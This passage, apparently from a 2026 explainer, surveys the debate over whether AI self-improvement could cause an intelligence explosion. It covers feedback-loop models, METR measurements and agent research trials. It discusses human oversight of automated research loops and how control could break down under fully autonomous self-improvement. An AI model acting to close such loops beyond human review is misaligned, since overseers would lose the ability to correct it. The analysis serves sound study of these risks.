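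Cotra made the related point that Narayanan was asking when AI would have transformed every job, which depends on the slowest adopters. She was asking where the first explosive consequence would appear, which may take only one adopter. She feared that AI's effects would come late and suddenly because companies were using it almost entirely to develop better AI. Narayanan called this a key disagreement and predicted that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

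Later in the conversation, though, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see into the companies and found AI systems working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. That answer is hard to reconcile with an unqualified "no matter what". He probably didn't expect companies to trust AI that much, and would take such trust as a sign that diffusion can go faster than he thought.

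### "Not a crux"

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that his response mostly talked past them, because his conclusion depended on self-improvement in a way theirs did not. They granted that they could have been much more explicit about this. They argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so improving a system's technical design can't remove them.

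Narayanan and Kapoor make separate claims about "building" and "deploying" AI. The obstacle to deployment is easy to see, since a better design wouldn't by itself change a hospital's rules or a country's laws. The obstacle to building is more contentious, because it implies that even a fully automated laboratory couldn't produce the most powerful kinds of AI without long experience of the outside world. The forecasters can accept much of the claim about deployment but not the one about building, since in their scenario the crucial advances happen in the laboratory.

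A footnote to the same passage says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This is consistent with the claim that self-improvement isn't a crux, because evidence can count against a view without overturning it. Suppose, for illustration, that Narayanan and Kapoor gave themselves a 10% chance of being wrong, and that self-improvement would raise it to 25%. They would then have reason to worry but not to abandon the thesis. If self-improvement would raise the chance to 70%, it would be a crux. They give no figures, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to their view.

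The footnote also leaves open why self-improvement should increase the chance at all. If the obstacles are external and a better design can't remove them, a company's success at improving designs should make no difference. It would matter only if Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure that the obstacles are external, or if they suspect that a laboratory able to automate its own research could do other things they had thought impossible in a laboratory. Both doubts are reasonable, but each makes self-improvement more relevant to their thesis than "not a crux" suggests.

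In the guide, the authors defend a modest thesis and a bold one under the same name. The modest thesis is that AI affects society through a long causal chain, and that its benefits and harms arise at deployment. The authors call this "almost tautological" and say it holds even if AI improves itself. A company automating its research could hardly prove such a weak claim false, so the footnote makes sense only for the bolder forecast that the chain will take decades to work through. The authors also tell readers that a new breakthrough shouldn't make them more sceptical of the thesis, but this advice needs an exception for the breakthrough in the footnote.

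They also say in the guide that their view and that of *AI 2027* are complete worldviews that don't mix well. So if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. That gives them good reason to watch closely for the one development they have singled out as a warning sign.

### What the two camps agreed

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published the joint article in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 where some of them had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

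The article says that when AI takes over part of the research process, something else becomes the bottleneck, and total progress speeds up, "but not dramatically so". This partly fits the forecasters' own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI that surpasses the best human coders makes overall AI progress only about two and a half times faster. Readers may disagree about whether that is dramatic. The forecasters expect the dramatic speedup when AI automates all of the research, and they add in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

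One reader of the joint article asked about a world in which AI does 60% or 70% of the work of AI research but people still supply the hypotheses and conceptual breakthroughs. By the article's reasoning, that world would still be normal, because human insight would set the pace. The forecasters would see it as a stage on the way to full automation, while Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to assume that the remaining 30% or 40% will be automated as the rest was.

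The article also states that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or ceased to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this because they doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI, which they see as a property of a system and its surroundings together. They think their framework might still help if strong AGI came more slowly, through the real world.

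Whether laboratories can reach strong AGI largely on their own is a clearer crux than self-improvement itself. If they can, automated research makes a fast arrival plausible, which would undermine the thesis. Otherwise, even very fast research will have to wait for evidence from outside the laboratory. The companies' attempt to automate their research will also test whether laboratories can do this.

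In the article, all five authors agree that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret. They want companies to publish information about capability trends, safety incidents and the rules they try to instil in their models. Narayanan had already told Cotra that he supported this kind of transparency.

But this agreement is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in the original essay that risks arise mainly from deployment, unless a company's use of its own AI counts as deployment. If it does, their advice to focus on deployment applies to AI companies as much as to hospitals and banks.

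### The reply in 2026

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan asked his audience to suppose that a company achieved self-improvement within the next year. He then distinguished four things that people often conflate: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. Companies could achieve self-improvement in a laboratory without immediately putting anyone out of work. AI could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving, because firms would gradually remove the obstacles to using existing ones.

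His examples are most convincing for superintelligence. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and ten to fifteen years, and nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. So some things can't be hurried by any amount of intelligence in a laboratory. But the forecasters need AI to be better than people at research, strategy and persuasion, and we can learn little about the limits there from the weather.

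Some readers took Anthropic's September chart of its automated research as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan replied on his Substack account, aisnakeoil, that task delegation is not task automation, which is not process automation, which is not faster progress, which is not recursive self-improvement, which is not an intelligence explosion.

A researcher who asks an AI to write the code for an experiment has delegated a task. The task is automated once the AI can do it without supervision. To automate the research process, AI would also have to decide which experiments to run and what to do with the results. Even then, progress might not speed up if the company ran short of chips or kept pursuing the wrong ideas. Faster progress might produce AI that is better at many things but no better at AI research, in which case there would be no feedback loop. If there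 were a loop, each round might still yield smaller gains than the last.

The chain is a good answer to anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from a chart of delegated work, but a weaker one to the forecasters. They think that each step makes the next more likely, not that the steps are identical. To rebut them, Narayanan has to explain why one step wouldn't make the next more likely.

He gives the most detailed reason for the gap between automating tasks and automating a process. He expects people to hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. They will be left with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize but essential. People will therefore remain a bottleneck even when AI does every task, as he believes has happened in software engineering. But AI might learn to do the work between tasks as well. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger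 dkalish reports that when Lifland debated Kapoor in May 2025, Kapoor foresaw an important role for people in monitoring and checking AI. Lifland thought this would be a brief transition before AI became the better monitor, though he conceded that Kapoor's prediction was plausible. He considered rapid progress much more likely.

Narayanan expects humans to remain a bottleneck and calls this a good thing, because people can stay in control as long as they oversee the research process at enough points. He thinks control could break down under "full RSI", in which AI runs the whole loop. He therefore thinks regulating closed research loops is more important and more practical than setting limits based on computing power or definitions of superintelligence. He welcomed a statement from OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it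 can be done safely. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as a closed loop, since a company could keep a person in it who approved everything without understanding much of it.

This proposal clarifies what "not a crux" can mean. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate. Their economic argument could hold even if AI improved itself, because firms and laws would still change slowly. Their safety argument depends on people keeping control of AI systems, and a closed research loop threatens that control. The forecasters' charge is therefore stronger on safety than on the economy. They had accused Narayanan of neglecting automated AI research, and by September 2026 he was proposing to regulate it.

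In November 2026, he and Kapoor founded a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced the lab, lists measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first among its four research directions. The three founders expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they say they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. Most evaluations use tasks whose success is easy to verify, whereas STABL plans to run regular tests of open-ended research.

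The founders still hold their main claim, that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They criticize people who assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, but also people who treat the obstacles as permanent. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, the founders want to know whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. On this view, people can widen an external bottleneck, so we can't infer from its existence alone how long the delay will be. A government that believed it was in a race might widen it quickly, as Kokotajlo predicts.

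Kapoor and colleagues say they want their measurements of self-improvement to give early warning of AI's potential impacts. There would be little to warn about if those impacts would arrive at the same slow pace regardless of what happened in the labs.

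## What models of the feedback loop show

Economists have modelled whether each step towards automated research leads to the next. Their models show how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to speed itself up, but they don't settle whether it is that strong, because nobody has good measurements for most of the quantities involved.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share f of research work s times faster and doesn't help with the rest. Research as a whole then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If f is 0.9 and s is 10, a 100-day project takes 19 days, with 9 for the work that AI speeds up and 10 for the rest, so it goes about 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 10 days, so the project can't go more than ten times faster.

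A large organization gets this gain only if people change jobs. Imagine a company with 90 researchers on work that AI can speed up and 10 on work that it can't, where every result needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI makes the 90 ten times as productive and nobody changes jobs, the company finishes no more research than before, because the 10 can't keep up. If about 43 of the 90 join the other group, the two groups keep pace and output rises to about 5.3 times its original level. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organizations are slow to reorganize could apply here, although moving 43 researchers is much easier than rebuilding a factory.

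AI can also take on some of the remaining work. If it learns to do half of the remaining tenth, f rises to 0.95 and the ceiling doubles to 20 times. At 0.99, the ceiling is 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves, and the company keeps moving labour and computing power to where they add most. The result depends on how fast that share shrinks. If each 1% improvement in AI cut that share by 0.5%, for instance, AI would have to become 100 times better to bring it down from 10% to 1%. The model doesn't cover shortages of computing power for experiments.

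### When progress speeds up and when it fades

The bottleneck formula gives the speed of research at one moment. To find out whether that speed would keep rising, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate a company whose AI has taken over all of its research. Their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, is from the research organization Forethought and extends earlier work by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth.

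S is the quality of the company's software, measured so that doubling S is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. In the simplest version of the model, two exponents determine how fast S grows. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. When AI does the research, better software also adds research labour, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − β).

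Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of S takes about 7% less time than the one before. With λ still at 0.6 and β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% more time.

Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up fairly slowly. If each doubling of software quality took 7% less time than the last, software would have to become about 1,000 times better before progress was twice as fast. For each doubling to take half as long as the last, λ would have to exceed β by 1.

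Software can't improve forever either. Davidson and Houlden guess that its practical limits lie six to sixteen tenfold improvements beyond the first AI that can do all of the research, and their model has r fall steadily to zero as software approaches them. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, when the software is 10 to 500 times better than at the start, and progress slows from then on.

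### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research workforce grew. Davidson and Houlden adjust an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision to fit the situation they want to model.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Count the gain from training more capable models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
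| Add improvements that developers make after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for computing power for experiments that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for hardware that stays at a fixed scale | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns that worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct estimate from historical data. The adjustments nearly triple it and then cut it by more than two thirds. Applying only the upward adjustments would give 4, and applying only the downward ones would give well below 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first.

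Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more confident that diminishing returns wouldn't stop the loop (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). They rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

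Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. This result depends on λ as well as r. Their average λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their combined output. Most models instead assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so output less than doubles. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speedup would take about three years and require a millionfold improvement in software, compared with a few hundredfold in their calculation.

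Chan and colleagues say the true r could be lower than estimated because computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. They also give reasons it could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they count a better AI as more researchers, even though a million mediocre researchers may not accomplish what one brilliant researcher can.

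### Computing power as a second input

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Labour and computing power are substitutes if extra labour can largely make up for the shortage, for example because researchers who think harder about each experiment need to run fewer. They are complements if it can't, because researchers still have to test even good ideas at scale.

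Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table applies Whitfill and Wu's formula to a company that adds research labour but no computing power, and gives the two inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling | Labour needed for 1.7 times the effort |
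|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | just under 2 times | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 times | 10 times | none | 2.9 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | none | 2.6 times |

The three cases don't differ enormously for small gains, but the difference is decisive for an intelligence explosion. If labour and computing power are complements, extra AI researchers soon stop helping. The loop could then cause an explosion only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone would already have caused one.

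The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. That pattern suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58.

But the companies' models were growing too, so if the experiments that matter are nearly as large as a company's biggest training run, each one became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

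The data are not enough to determine which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed a lot over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Later work hasn't resolved the conflict. Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get and measure the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

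Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips would run out of ways to use its better algorithms. They add that researchers may have found this kind of improvement only because their companies kept building larger models, in which case AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds.

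A company could also escape the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones changes the outcome only if that ability keeps improving, because every chip then yields more useful experiments.

### From labour uplift to research acceleration

Davidson and Houlden choose the middle case, an elasticity of 1, and give labour and computing power equal weight. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If AI lets a company's researchers do four times as much work with the same chips, progress only doubles. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, the company needs 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9, times as much labour.

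This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration, the figure they derive from METR's recent estimates, much more significant than a 1.7-fold labour uplift. Accelerating AI progress as a whole by the same factor could take even more labour. If software accounts for only half of that progress, software must advance 2.4 times as fast to make the total 1.7 times as fast, and by the square-root rule this takes nearly six times the labour.

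But the rule measures only the amount of work. An AI that chooses better experiments saves computing power as well as time, so it could speed up research even if nobody produces more code.

Davidson and Houlden use the same rule to estimate how much software progress would speed up when AI first took over all the research. They imagine the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. By their formula, the faster thinking multiplies the pace of progress by 5.5 and the extra workers multiply it by another 2.8, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. After comparing this with surveys of researchers, they settle on a more cautious median of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32.

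Their simulations give about a 60% chance that the company would then make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. At their median settings, most of the gain comes from the initial jump, because the loop itself speeds up only slightly. They write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they think a period of progress at three times the usual rate is likely, and a period at thirty times is unlikely without a radically new approach to AI.

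### The AI Futures Model

The forecasters' own model, from the AI Futures Project, treats coding and research taste separately. It works as a cycle:

1. The company's training compute and the efficiency of its software together determine how capable its AI is.
2. More capable AI automates more of the coding, so the company needs less human labour to run experiments, though it still needs chips.
3. More capable AI also has better research taste, so the company learns more from each experiment.
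4. The extra research makes the software more efficient, and the cycle begins again.

In the model, automating coding can't keep progress accelerating on its own, because the supply of chips soon limits how many experiments can be run. Improvements in research taste can sustain the acceleration even with a fixed supply of chips, as long as taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This happened in about 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings for the December 2025 version.

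The model also requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. It originally relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. Coding uplift, the measure they prefer, is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

A simple calculation illustrates the coding-uplift method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.2, it would take 33 months. If the uplift were 2 but the gain doubled every three and a half months, roughly as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would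 take 15 months. The result is therefore sensitive to the current uplift and the doubling time, and nobody has measured either well.

Assumptions about partly automated research matter just as much. AI Futures Project reported that its December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before then.

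In August 2026 the forecasters also changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes extremely fast takeoffs less likely. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI progress can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time each round of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A fixed training time would therefore rule out this extreme case, but progress could still be faster than exponential.

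The model has since failed a test. Even with the most aggressive settings its authors used in August, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI progress would be at least 1.7 times faster by November 2026. The forecasters now think this has happened, and in response they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. That is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it can't show that the model has the right structure, and they haven't worked out why the model was wrong.

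METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a much simpler model, with 8 parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. It doesn't depend on fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, yet most of its simulations still show research output rising between 300 and 3,000 times by 2035. The simulations assume that computing power keeps growing at its current rate, so they don't show how much AI alone could raise output with a fixed supply of chips.

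### The sceptics' case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, progress gets harder over time, and companies have kept up their pace only by spending exponentially more.

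If he is right about the spending, AI has to get better at research just to stop progress from slowing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year while companies' research staff and computing power also tripled. If hiring and chip purchases slowed, AI would have to make up for the lost growth before it could speed up progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but by a smaller margin. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about four and a half points. Progress sustains itself if those points at least double the company's research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

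Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. On this evidence, the loop would need to strengthen by less than a factor of two, far less than Naam's five to ten. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's work, not the company's total research effort. If total effort had grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, the loop would need to strengthen by as much as Naam says.

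The team also explains how the loop could start strongly and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". Some improvements have low ceilings. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. And if AI improves one part of the training process but not another, the part it can't improve comes to make up most of the cost, as in the bottleneck formula.

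The models already include the finding that ideas get harder to find, as a β above zero. That finding doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because AI might add research labour fast enough to compensate.

The 9% figure is also an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising quickly. In surveys cited by Lifland and colleagues, coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so most of the gain came towards the end. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would produce a false trend only if the overestimate were growing. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return per point is probably rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR's measurements of faster progress at Anthropic also count against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration.

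More importantly for the normal-technology thesis, AI progress could be very fast for a while even if the loop can't sustain itself. Suppose software quality had been doubling every three months and full automation made progress eight times faster, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case. If r were only 0.8, with λ at 0.6, progress would slow from the first day, but the company would still make five years' worth of software progress in about two years before returning to its old pace. The sceptics' calculation casts doubt on a runaway loop, but not on a burst of this size. AI may not bring an eightfold jump, though, if earlier, weaker systems have already found the easy improvements.

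### Which limits the models include

These models include two of the limits in "AI as Normal Technology". One is the difficulty of finding new ideas, which is part of β. β also reflects any herding among past human researchers, and nobody knows whether AI researchers would herd more or less. The other limit is scarce hardware, which the models include as a limited supply of computing power for experiments.

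The models mostly leave out organizational friction. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to let people understand what the AI is doing, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that companies go as fast as technically possible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company able to automate its research might still employ people to do it, because of regulation or slow adoption, but they don't estimate how much this would slow progress. These results are therefore closer to upper limits on speed than to predictions, at least for a company that keeps people in charge.

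The most serious omission is real-world data, which Narayanan and Kapoor think the most powerful AI will need. Davidson and Houlden's model can't show whether a laboratory could do without such data, because it measures capability with a single number and assumes that more efficient training will keep raising that number as it has in recent years. Chan and colleagues discuss the problem but leave it out of their calculation. They expect AI to get quick feedback on its own research, but think that fields such as biology may need slower and more expensive data.

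Cunningham and colleagues come closest to including Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. One version of their model separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. If the data needed for the broad abilities is missing, better algorithms might gradually stop improving them, and AI could become extremely good at improving AI without becoming much more useful elsewhere. They see no sign so far that better algorithms are losing their effect on capability, but their evidence is benchmark scores, which mostly reflect tasks whose answers are easy to check.

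## What controlled tests show about AI doing research

Both the forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor use controlled tests to judge how close AI is to automating research, but they disagree about what a good score means. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's measurements of which coding tasks AI can complete, though flawed, are the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues accept, in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that AI agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. But they object that tests of such tasks cover only a narrow part of AI research.

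Nobody knows how large that part is. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are judgments, and most tests cover only a few of the tasks.

### Tasks with a clear score

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, was one of the first tests of AI research to compare AI directly with people. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. The problems allow many approaches, but they are well-specified because a program scores every result. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as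 the agents.

METR's "time horizon" is a single number based on the idea that AI does better on short tasks than on long ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate changes as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An AI with a time horizon of four hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, though it may need much less time itself.

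METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). After the same update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

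A forecast based on this trend also depends on how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo had required a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Choosing the threshold, unlike measuring the trend, requires a judgment about how test performance relates to the job, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

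The measurements are also getting less reliable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the best models now do so well on the test tasks that the results depend more on how researchers analyse the data. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. That is less than six weeks of progress at the forecasters' doubling time, so it matters little for the trend. The larger problem is that METR has too few tasks that the best models still fail.

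Other tests of well-specified research have similar designs. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model's scores on question-answering tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model and another on using weaker models to train stronger ones. The paper also cites a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard saying that a person had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

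AI researchers have disagreed about what success on such tests would mean. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, six participants predicted that AI able to solve the existing tests could automate a significant part of AI research. Some of them described their work in ways that suggested such AI might take over half of researchers' hours. Two others objected that research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks.

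### Whether AI makes developers faster

Benchmarks test what AI can do alone, so measuring how much it helps people takes a different kind of experiment. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

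METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers kept out of the study tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI.

The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. Its finding about self-assessment remains relevant because companies still rely on their own staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

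### Two papers that agents tried to write

Kapoor and Narayanan have tried to test open-ended work directly through CRUX, a project that gives agents long, realistic assignments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project's first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. The agent needed help once, when it forgot where to find some credentials.

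Kirgis and colleagues devised "shadow evaluations" for AI research. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The other way to test open-ended research is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers, but conference reviews are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

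CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. To work on each paper's question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for graphics processors (GPUs), and full access to a computer and the web. One author of each original paper then scored the agent's work.

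| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU servers, and the only technical fault they couldn't resolve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before seeing any results, nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

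The agents' research decisions were much worse. Their initial ideas resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents quickly abandoned these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

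The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers found many of the faults that human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both final papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which was enough to disqualify them.

The AI reviewers' criticisms are a reason to think this weakness might not last. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies can use its verdicts to train AI to do better research. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers were judging quality or would have rejected any paper.

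The team repeated the tabular-data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding-agent tool Codex, to check that the result didn't depend on one model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a more realistic dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no novel contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its allotted time left.

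### What two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. An agent with that chance would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The agents' logs are more informative because similar mistakes appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol.

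The study also has no human baseline. The original papers took far longer than six days to produce, so the results show that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not that a person would have done better in the same time. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have made them more likely to present a failed search as a negative finding.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and most of the other materials so others can check their interpretation. Bias could have affected how they explained the failures, but it's unlikely to account for papers that broke the page limit and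 drew general conclusions from a few small tests.

### A discovery that a computer can score

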